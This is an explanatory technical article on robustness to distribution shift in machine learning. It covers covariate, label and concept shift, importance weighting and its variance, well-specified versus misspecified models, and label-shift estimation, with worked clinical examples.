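# Robustness to distribution shift in machine learning: well-specified models, partially specified models and training on several distributions

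## What is distribution shift, and what has to be assumed about it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it encounters in use. The usual guarantees of machine learning hold only when the two match, and they seldom match exactly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recognizer that has learned from clean recordings, which transcribes noisy speech badly and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Some of the researchers had seen this happen in recognizers they were training. This confidence causes much of the harm, because a user has no reason to check a wrong transcript unless it is marked as doubtful.

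*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside sources. For nearly a quarter of the algorithms, AUC fell by at least 0.1. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 contest for software that classifies skin lesions. The best entry's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) was 82.0% on images of a familiar kind and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of a real clinic. Part of the drop came from diseases missing from the training data, which were especially hard to classify. Shift can also occur after software has been in use for years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis alert had to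 be taken out of service because it could not adapt to the change in patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. Most causes of shift are mundane, such as the new clinical protocols, seasons, changes in social behavior and recording errors listed in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*.

To state the problem exactly, write x for an input, such as an X-ray, and y for the outcome to predict, such as a diagnosis. The training distribution, p0, is the distribution of pairs (x, y) from which the labeled training examples come. The test distribution, p*, is the one the model meets in use. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, and the risk of a model f on a distribution is its expected loss there:

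risk of f on p* = average of loss(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from p*

Training lowers the risk on p0, but the user bears the risk on p*. Usually the developer has many labeled pairs from p0, many unlabeled inputs from p*, and few or no labels from p*, because labeling takes expert time. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gathered much of the early work on this situation. One contributor, Amos Storkey, doubted that the case with no test labels is realistic, since "only the most foolhardy practitioner" would use such predictions without ever validating them in the new setting. His objection is fair, but validation takes time, and the system runs without test labels until they arrive.

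Amodei and colleagues set two goals for this situation. The model should often perform well on p*, and when it performs badly, there should be a warning so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example that fits all the main kinds of shift. In August a clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The predictor flags about 0.1% of new patients for several months, then 5% in January. The predictor has not been changed, so the X-rays must have changed. The clinic needs to know whether the predictor is still accurate and how many patients actually have pneumonia.

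The answer depends on what else changed. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose other clinics have started forwarding their suspicious-looking X-rays for a second opinion. More of January's X-rays look suspicious, but a patient with a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia as before.

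Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, during a winter outbreak more patients are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray.

Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes. For example, a different infection may now cause the same shadows on the lung, or physicians may have adopted a new diagnostic criterion.

Knowing what causes what helps in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Label shift is the natural assumption when y causes x. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift suits cases where x causes y. Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer five years ahead from present smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes people's habits, but it gives no reason to revise the risk for a person whose habits are known.

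The types in this list can overlap, and papers define concept shift differently. Label shift normally changes p(y|x) as well. For example, during an outbreak the same cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia. This change follows a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, which makes label shift easier to handle than concept shift in general. A popular taxonomy, set out in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), reserves "concept shift" for cases where either p(x) or p(y) stays the same, and puts more complicated shifts in a residual category. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) instead defines concept shift as a change in both p(y|x) and p(x|y), and calls it the hardest type for any system that learns from data, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

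A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of assumption matters. A clinic records only whether each X-ray has a shadow. Of 1,000 training patients, 100 have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 80 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900, so 64% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, compared with 2.3% of those without. The predictor predicts pneumonia for every patient with a shadow and is wrong about 65 patients, an error rate of 6.5%. In January, the share of X-rays with a shadow rises from 12.5% to 35%, and no diagnoses are available yet.

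If this is covariate shift, the old percentages still apply to each kind of X-ray, and the pneumonia rate is 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.023, or about 24%. If it is label shift, the rate q must satisfy 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.35, which gives 40%. If a second infection now leaves the same shadow, so that only 30% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, the rate is 12%.

| Explanation of January | What has stayed the same | Patients with pneumonia | Pneumonia among patients with a shadow | Predictor's error |
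|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Chance of pneumonia given the X-ray | 24% | 64% | 14% |
| Label shift | Look of the X-ray given the diagnosis | 40% | 91% | 11% |
| Concept shift (one case of many) | Neither of these | 12% | 30% | 26% |

All three rows fit the same labeled training data and the same unlabeled January X-rays. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, analyze a continuous version in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. In that version, every classifier's error under covariate shift differs from its error under label shift, so a method that estimates one correctly must get the other wrong. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise concludes that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Both assumptions could hold together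 in degenerate cases, such as when the X-ray determines the diagnosis with certainty, because label shift would then leave p(y|x) unchanged.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The clinic's problem is general. The labeled training data provide information about p0, and the unlabeled test inputs provide information about p*(x). But the risk on p* also depends on p*(y|x), and the data provide no information about that without an assumption connecting it to p0. Suppose two worlds have the same p0 and the same p*(x), but every test input has the opposite label. A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier. If that classifier is right on 90% of test inputs in one world, it is right on 10% in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 1, so in at least one world it does no better than random guessing.

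Covariate shift, the most popular assumption, does not always rule out such pairs of worlds, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. Training inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and test inputs fall only on the even-numbered points. The two input distributions are almost the same by the theory's distance measure, which compares how much probability each puts on any interval. Covariate shift also holds trivially, because no point ever has two different labels. Yet the even-numbered points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner cannot tell which.

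The full theorems concern pairs of assumptions. Covariate shift and similar input distributions are not enough for learning, and neither are covariate shift and the existence of a simple classifier that does well on both distributions. Earlier work had already shown that the remaining pair, similar inputs and a shared good classifier, is enough, and covariate shift adds nothing to it. The negative results are worst-case results. They show that every algorithm fails on some labeling, but not how often real shifts are that difficult.

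The construction seems artificial because its training and test inputs never overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift, or change in p(y|x), is ill-defined where the inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples. If every test input also has some probability under p0, covariate shift and unlimited data together determine p*(y|x) uniquely, which statisticians call identification. Garg and colleagues count covariate shift among the workable assumptions when this overlap condition holds.

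But real datasets are finite, and in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* Shai Ben-David objected that when the space of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, as it is for images or text, the same input hardly ever appears in both training and test data. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so Ben-David called the assumption "practically vacuous" unless we also restrict the possible labeling functions. Ben-David and Urner later showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples required grows without bound as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabeled ones from p*, which are often much cheaper to collect.

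The second goal, a warning when performance is bad, is in general no easier than the first. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on p* is identifiable if and only if the assumptions, together with p0 and p*(x), determine p*(y|x). Measuring accuracy is then as hard as finding the best predictor. In the clinic, the predictor's error is 11%, 14% or 26% depending on the story (last column of the table), and it could be anything from 0 to 100% if p*(y|x) is unrestricted.

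It is reasonable to object that real labels do not behave like those of the odd and even points. If every neighbor of a test input has label 0, the input probably has label 0 too. This is an assumption about the labeling function, of the kind Ben-David asked for. His example was the assumption that some linear function of the inputs approximates the labels well. Practical methods differ mainly in which assumption of this kind they make.

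### Three choices of what to assume

A model family is the set of distributions, or of relations between input and outcome, that a learning method chooses from. All straight lines form one family, and all settings of a neural network's weights form another. A family is well-specified if it contains the true distribution or relation and misspecified if it does not, as when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relation. A partially specified model makes assumptions about some features of the distribution and none about the rest. In linear regression, for example, one can assume that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise that averages zero at every input, and assume nothing else about the shape of the noise. This assumption yields moment conditions, which are equations that require certain averages to be zero, and these can be enough to determine the linear function.

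Amodei and colleagues used this distinction to sort the remedies for distribution shift into three groups, which still cover most of the field.

Well-specified methods assume that the model family can express the truth. If covariate shift also holds, the same member of that family predicts best under both p0 and p*, so the remaining error comes from having finite data. Importance weighting also relies on covariate shift, and weights each training example by p*(x)/p0(x) so that the training data can stand in for test data. Some well-specified methods instead model the whole distribution and assume that something else stays fixed, such as p(x|y). The stated obstacles are that well-specified models are hard to build, that nobody had a complete account of how to maintain uncertainty on a new distribution after finite training, and that misspecification is hard to detect.

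With partial specification, the developer accepts that a complete and correct model is probably out of reach and assumes only what the task needs. For example, a clinic might assume that its predictor and two other tests make errors independently of one another, given the patient's true condition, without modeling the X-rays themselves. Most of the tools come from econometrics, and Amodei and colleagues thought the obstacle at the time was that they had not been developed enough within machine learning. They also asked whether the approach can ever get beyond simple situations or conservative predictions.

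The remaining family of methods trains a model on many distributions, in the hope that if it works on all of them, it will work on a new one. The clinic would pool X-rays from many hospitals, scanners and seasons. This assumes that the new hospital differs from the old ones in roughly the ways they differ from each other, an assumption that is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down. Amodei and colleagues asked for stress tests of these models on distributions substantially unlike any in training, and thought it would probably still be necessary to recognize inputs too novel for a good prediction.

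## What does a correct model gain when only the inputs change?

A developer who expects covariate shift can use importance weighting, or can train as usual and rely on the model family being well-specified. Ordinary training is better when the family is well-specified, sometimes by a factor of thousands. Otherwise, it can produce a model that performs poorly on p*, and more data will not fix this.

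### How importance weighting works

The standard source for the method is Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The idea is to take the risk on p* and multiply and divide by p0(x):

risk on p* = ∫∫ loss(f(x), y) p(y|x) p*(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ loss(f(x), y) p(y|x) [p*(x)/p0(x)] p0(x) dy dx

= average of w(x) · loss(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from p0, where w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x)

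The weight w(x) involves only the inputs because p0 and p* share p(y|x) under covariate shift. The division also requires overlap, so p0(x) must be positive wherever p*(x) is. The last line is an average over training pairs, which the developer has. So for any model chosen in advance, the weighted average loss on the training examples is an unbiased estimate of the risk on p*, meaning that its average over all possible training sets equals the true risk. The developer can use this estimate to judge a model or minimize it to train one.

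In the clinic example, each training X-ray with a shadow gets a weight of 0.35/0.125 = 2.8, the share of such X-rays in January divided by their share in training. Each one without a shadow gets 0.65/0.875 = 0.74. The predictor's 65 training errors were 45 false alarms, all on X-rays with a shadow, and 20 missed cases, all on X-rays without one. After weighting, these count as 45 × 2.8 + 20 × 0.74, or about 141 errors per 1,000, which is the 14% in the covariate-shift row of the earlier table.

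An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. If a few examples carry most of the weight, the result depends on a few labels. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

n / (average of w(x)² over p0),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. For the clinic it is 684 out of 1,000, a modest price.

Weighting can shrink the effective sample size very fast as the shift grows. Suppose a single input x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and m in testing. The weight is exp(mx − m²/2) and the average of its square over the training distribution is exp(m²), so n examples have an effective sample size of n/exp(m²). For 10,000 examples, that is about 3,679 at m = 1, 183 at m = 2 and 1 at m = 3. At m = 3, half of the test inputs exceed 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training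 inputs do.

A change in spread can be worse than a change in mean. If the test distribution is N(0,s²), the average squared weight is 1/(s√(2 − s²)). At s² = 1.9, the 10,000 examples are still equivalent to about 4,359 unweighted ones, but once s² reaches 2, the average is infinite. The weighted estimate is then still unbiased, but its variance is infinite. It can look stable for a long time before an extreme training input with a very large weight appears.

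All of this assumes that the developer knows w(x), which is rarely true. Estimating p0 and p* separately and dividing p* by p0 works poorly when there are many input variables, because the densities are hard to estimate. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, therefore proposed estimating the ratio directly. One simple direct method is to pool equal numbers of training and test inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If c(x) is the probability that x came from the test set, then c(x) = p*(x)/(p0(x) + p*(x)), so w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). Another method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights to make the training inputs match the test inputs on a large collection of averages. Better estimation does not remove the variance in the bell-curve examples, because those calculations already use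 the exact ratio.

### What a correct family gains

A model with parameters β gives outcome y probability f(y|x; β) at input x, and its loss is −log f(y|x; β). Maximum likelihood picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set. If the model family is well-specified, with true parameters β*, then at any input the expected loss of another β exceeds that of β* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their outcome distributions differ that is never negative. Tian (2024) uses this in *Lecture 3* to show that β* has the lowest risk under every input distribution. A shift in the inputs changes how much errors at each input contribute to the risk, but it doesn't change which parameters are best.

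Weighting is then unnecessary, and it is also wasteful. Shimodaira showed that with a correct family and a large sample, equal weights are the best weights. This left open what happens in smaller samples, and whether some cleverer method, outside the class of weighted likelihoods, could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions. Their result uses two matrices, known as Fisher information matrices, with S for the source of the training data and T for the target:

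I_S = average second-derivative matrix of the loss in β, at β*, for inputs from p0

I_T = the same average for inputs from p*

In both, the outcomes follow the true model. The matrix I_S measures how precisely the training data determine the parameters: with n examples, the estimates have a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. The matrix I_T measures how much an error in the parameters costs on p*. Multiplying the two and adding up the diagonal (the trace, Tr) gives the size of the excess risk, which is the risk beyond that of the true model:

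excess risk on p* is of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Ge and colleagues proved that unweighted maximum likelihood achieves this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, once n passes a certain threshold. They also proved that for any method, there are true parameters for which its average excess risk is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). So no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor, even if it uses the test inputs, which maximum likelihood does not.

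The bell-curve example shows how large the gain is. Let y = a + bx plus noise of variance 1, with training inputs from N(0,1) and test inputs from N(m,1). Then I_S is the identity matrix, I_T has rows (1, m) and (m, 1 + m²), and the trace is 2 + m². For large n, the corresponding quantity for weighted maximum likelihood is exp(m²) times this trace.

| Shift in mean, m | What 10,000 weighted examples are worth | Trace, unweighted | Same quantity, weighted |
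|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3,679 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 183 | 6 | 328 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | about 89,000 |

At m = 3, with 10,000 examples, the unweighted line has an extra mean squared error of about 0.0011, compared with a noise variance of 1. The error is this small because points near zero determine the slope of a line quite well, and if the relation is a line, the slope is the same at 3. Weighting discards most of that information by concentrating on the few training points near 3.

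### When the family is wrong

Now suppose that y = x² exactly, the training inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the model is a straight line. With unlimited data, least squares gives y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or 0.0056. On test inputs uniform on [1,2], the same line has a mean squared error of 241/180, or 1.34. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The typical error on [0,1] is only 0.075, so if the labels were noisy, a test for misspecification could easily miss the curvature. Standard errors that assume the line is correct would not reveal it either.

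A quadratic family contains the true function y = x², so three exact points are enough to recover it everywhere. Noisy labels make this harder because extrapolation magnifies errors in the coefficients. The trace is 3 for test inputs on [0,1] and 255 for test inputs on [1,2]. Even so, with 10,000 examples and noise variance 1, the extra error on [1,2] is only about 0.026. The error can be this small even though the training and test inputs do not overlap, because the formula for the curve connects their labels. The impossibility example with odd and even points had no such connection.

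Importance weighting cannot improve the line in this example, because every training input lies outside the test range and gets a weight of zero. It can help when the ranges overlap. If the training inputs instead cover [0,2] evenly and the test inputs stay on [1,2], the weight is 2 on the upper half of the training range and 0 on the lower half. The unweighted line is then y = 2x − 2/3, with an error of 16/180 on the test inputs. The weighted line is y = 3x − 13/6, with an error of 1/180, the lowest any line can achieve there. Weighting makes the quadratic fit worse. The weighted and unweighted fits both converge to the truth, but weighting discards half the examples and doubles the excess error.

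Ge and colleagues' results for misspecified families fit this pattern. In some cases, unweighted maximum likelihood does not converge to the best parameters for p* as the sample grows, but the weighted version does. They bound the weighted version's excess risk by a quantity that again shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, provided the weights stay below a fixed limit W. They also construct a case in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor. This optimality result is much weaker than the one for correct families because it covers only that case.

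So weighting is the better choice when the model family is wrong in a way that increases error on p*, the weights are moderate, and the sample is large enough to offset the extra variance. In the overlapping line example with noise variance 1, a few dozen training examples are enough. With large weights or little data, a biased fit with lower variance may be preferable.

A compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the bell-curve example with m = 3, setting λ = 1/2 raises the effective sample size from about 1 to about 1,054, but the model is then the best fit for inputs with mean 1.5, halfway to where it will be used. Choosing λ well depends on how wrong the family is, which the developer usually does not know. Instead of choosing one λ, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model for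 each of several values and average them, in proportions that depend on the data. They prove that with a misspecified linear model the result is, for large samples, as good as the best possible average of these candidates. With a correct linear model, a suitable penalty moves nearly all the averaging weight to the unweighted fit. The developer therefore does not have to decide in advance whether the model is correct.

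### Kernel methods

The results so far concern families with a fixed number of parameters. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows that misspecification also matters for kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, even though common choices of similarity give families with infinitely many dimensions. The paper studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from the family while penalizing complexity. As the sample grows, its prediction converges to the function in the family closest to the truth, with closeness measured according to the weights. If the truth is in the family, the prediction converges to it under any reasonable weights. Otherwise, the unweighted method converges to the best approximation for p0, and only the weighted one converges to the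 best approximation for p*. Even a very flexible family can exclude the truth, for example when it contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump.

A correct family also gives less protection with kernel methods than in the fixed-parameter case. Ge and colleagues report a 2023 result by Cong Ma, Reese Pathak and Martin Wainwright on kernel families that contain the true function. When the density ratio has an upper limit, unweighted kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is optimal in the worst case. When the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, a version with truncated weights is optimal, and plain empirical risk minimization is provably worse. A plausible reason is that a very flexible method learns each part of the function mostly from nearby examples. Training points near 0 determine a line's slope even at 3, but they give little information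 about how a function behaves at 3 if it can bend in between.

Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study covariate shift with a wrong model family for a broader class of kernel methods. They show that truncating the weights gives nearly optimal convergence rates when the family is correct, even if the true weights are unbounded. They also prove rates for the misspecified case, which depend on how far the true function lies outside the family and how heavy-tailed the weights are.

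### Are large networks close enough to correct?

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because modern models have so many parameters that the problem is "approximately" well-specified. This argument has some merit. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that a larger model family can approximate the true function better, which is consistent with findings that models with more parameters than training examples are often more robust to covariate shift.

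But finite data limit what a learner can choose from even the largest family. The family of all computer programs contains any relation that a computer can reproduce. For a given set of inputs, n yes-or-no labels can form at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a fixed learning rule can reach at most 2ⁿ programs. It therefore cannot reach most programs longer than n bits. If the true relation requires a longer program than the data can support, the learner is effectively choosing from a family that does not contain the truth, like the person fitting a line to x². There may also be no program that describes nature exactly.

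This is a worst-case argument, and a short program may predict almost as well as the true one, which would be enough in practice. But a model can be almost right on p0 and badly wrong on p*, as the straight line was. By the weighting identity, if the weight never exceeds W, the average squared gap between model and truth on p* is at most W times the gap on p0. A network that is very accurate in training therefore remains fairly accurate under a moderate shift. Without a limit on the weights there is no such guarantee, and the most concerning test inputs are those that were rare or absent in training.

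Even when a model class contains the true function, training may not find it. Polynomials of degree up to 50 include x², but infinitely many of them pass through any ten training points, and at x = 2 they take every possible value. The training procedure determines which one the developer gets. Ge and colleagues rule this out by requiring the loss to have a single minimum and the information matrices to be invertible. Large networks generally satisfy neither condition, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Their upper bound also applies only above a certain sample size. Even for ordinary linear regression with d inputs, that size grows from about d for a small shift in the mean to about d³ for a large one, which is a billion examples when d is 1,000. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem does not prove it.

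We can therefore reasonably hope that large networks are nearly well-specified where the training data are dense, but this gives us no reason to expect the near-optimal extrapolation seen in the bell-curve example.

### What weighting does in deep networks

Weighting often has no lasting effect on large networks, even though it should help them if they are only approximately correct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how often the networks labeled a picture "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data, the weights and the labels had no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test picture.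 Networks that differed only in their random starting point gave the same label about as often, at 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% was calculated after a majority vote over nine starting points. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases showed the same pattern.

A straight line has to make errors somewhere, and the example weights determine where. They lose this effect in a large network because it can fit every training label, which leaves no training errors to shift. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, continued training of a linear classifier on separable data moves it toward the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for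 deep learning*, developed the theory behind Byrd and Lipton's observation, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended it to methods that change the example weights during training.

Zhai and colleagues' argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. Only one reachable setting of the parameters fits all the labels exactly, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same place. For very wide neural networks, they prove that the difference in predictions between the two shrinks toward zero as the width grows. The proof requires the example weights to converge to positive values, but the weights can come from any source. It therefore also applies to weights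 chosen for covariate shift, which Byrd and Lipton did not test directly because they weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift.

Weights lose their effect once a network reaches perfect training accuracy, even if the network is badly wrong on p*. These results therefore do not confirm that large networks are well-specified and do not need weights.

Some forms of regularization can make the importance weights matter again. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found an effect with an L2 penalty and none with dropout. Byrd and Lipton noted that the L2 remedy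 is awkward because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that has no obvious connection to the shift. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty does not help unless it is strong enough to noticeably reduce training accuracy.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) change the loss instead in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* They trace the problem to cross-entropy falling exponentially as an example moves farther onto the correct side of the boundary. If the loss falls more slowly, like 1/z^α for an example at distance z, the final boundary does depend on the weights. In their experiments on label shift and on changes in the mix of subgroups, this gave up to 9% better test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. In the case they analyze, the best weights are roughly the cube of the usual ones, so p*(x)/p0(x) is not necessarily the right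 weight for this kind of loss.

### Recent attempts to tame the weights

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 starts from the ratio. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the weights while a deep network trains. Earlier versions of the method solved a full matching problem for every small batch of examples. Theirs updates the previous weights in a few steps, which takes less computation but does not address the variance that large weights cause.

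Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate ratios that have no upper limit. They first estimate the ratio of p* to a mixture of p0 and p*. If a fraction α of the mixture comes from p*, this ratio cannot exceed 1/α, which makes it much easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back to the ordinary ratio. Given enough unlabeled inputs and some smoothness, the resulting regression converges at a nearly optimal rate. Their main condition on the shift is that some power of w(x) higher than the square has a finite average. This excludes the N(0,s²) example once s² reaches 2. The example with m = 3 meets this condition, but its average squared weight is still about 8,100, so a good rate of convergence helps little unless the sample is huge.

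Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating the ratio at all. They train two functions together, a predictor f and a helper b, by minimizing

average of (f(x) + b(x) − y)² over training pairs + λ · average of b(x)² over test inputs

and then keep only f. The helper can absorb the predictor's errors, but it pays for doing so wherever test inputs are common. The predictor therefore has to be accurate there itself. With unlimited data and a flexible enough helper, this amounts to minimizing the predictor's squared error on p* with a weight of p0(x)/(p0(x) + λp*(x)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

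One of Yamamoto and Wainwright's experiments has 4,096 input variables and 1,024 labeled examples, and the mean of the inputs shifts by a distance of up to 3. At that distance the average squared weight is exp(9), as in the one-variable example, so the effective sample size is less than one. Exact importance weighting deteriorated quickly as the shift grew, and TILT was the most stable method. TILT also did better than ordinary training on images that became progressively darker and blurrier. But they used some labeled test data, which many developers do not have, to choose settings such as λ, and they note that the method still needs broader testing on natural shifts. TILT also still relies on overlap, because the bounded weight is zero wherever p0(x) is zero. For the move from [0,1] to [1,2], the criterion is therefore zero for every predictor, good or bad.

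Another way to reduce the variance is to ignore shifts that have no bearing on the outcome. If a hospital changes its brand of scanner and the brand is unrelated to the disease, the full density ratio still varies with the brand, which adds noise. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to compress each input into a few features that predict the label, then compute weights from those features alone. In a model they can solve exactly, each irrelevant variable that shifts multiplies the excess risk of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3, where τ measures the size of its shift. With τ = 0.9, one such variable multiplies the risk by 1.27, and 20 multiply it by about 119. Weights based only on the one relevant variable avoid this increase.

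The gains in their experiments were smaller and came largely from the features. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, networks that started from random parameters reached 37.0% accuracy with ordinary weights and no learned features, 66.7% with learned features and no weights, and 68.9% with both learned features and weights computed from them. With networks already trained on a large image collection, the method was less accurate than every listed alternative on three of the four sources. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that photographs from different sources may not satisfy covariate shift. If the photographs don't satisfy it, even perfect weights would correct only part of the change.

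## What can be done when the labeling rule itself changes?

Covariate-shift weighting fails when p(y|x) changes. Under label shift, though, p(y|x) changes in an orderly way, by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x|y) is fixed, the developer can calculate the new p(y|x) from the old one and the new class frequencies. Finding those frequencies requires a model of how inputs arise from outcomes, but a crude one can be enough, such as the sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic test.

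### Label shift worked through

Suppose a test for an infection flags 90% of infected patients (a sensitivity of 0.9) and clears 80% of the others (a specificity of 0.8). In the training data, 10% of patients were infected, so the test flagged 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27% of them. It now flags 55%. If label shift holds, the new prevalence q satisfies

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55

so q = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5.

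The higher prevalence also changes every individual prediction. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a rule for correcting the predictions without retraining the classifier. Each class's old probability is multiplied by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a patient's probability of infection was 0.30 at the training prevalence of 0.1, and the prevalence is now 0.5. The rule gives 0.30 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.5 for infected and 0.70 × 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.39 for not infected, so the patient's new probability of infection is 1.5/1.89, or about 0.79.

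### Estimating the new frequencies

With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system with one equation for each class i:

share of new cases predicted as i = sum over classes j of P(predict i | class j) × p*(class j)

The probabilities P(predict i | class j) form the confusion matrix, which the developer measures on labeled data. Lipton and colleagues, who trace the idea back to epidemiology in the 1960s, assume that label shift holds, that every class that occurs in use also occurs in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. They do not require the classifier to be accurate or well calibrated.

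A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the infection example, the calculation divides any error in the flagged share by 0.7, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If both were 0.55, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of 2 percentage points in the flagged share would become an error of 20 points in prevalence. Lipton and colleagues' general error bound also grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible. The bound does not depend on the number of input variables, so the method suits images.

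Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of only its decisions. It starts from the training prevalence, corrects every new patient's probability with the rule above, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence, and repeats. In the infection example, the estimates are 10%, 19%, 29%, 38% and 44%, and they continue toward 50%. The method is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, so each step makes the new data more probable under the model until that probability reaches a peak. It also assumes label shift, and it needs reasonably accurate probabilities and enough new cases.

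Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of examples from each class and tested them on data in which one class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Estimate of the 20%, EM | Estimate, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
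| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

They measured the confusion matrix on the training set, where a classifier usually makes fewer errors than on new cases, and this may explain part of the confusion-matrix method's disadvantage. Lipton and colleagues use held-out data for that step. But *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that later comparisons also favored EM when the developer first calibrates the probabilities. Zhang's own estimator did better still on two standard image datasets.

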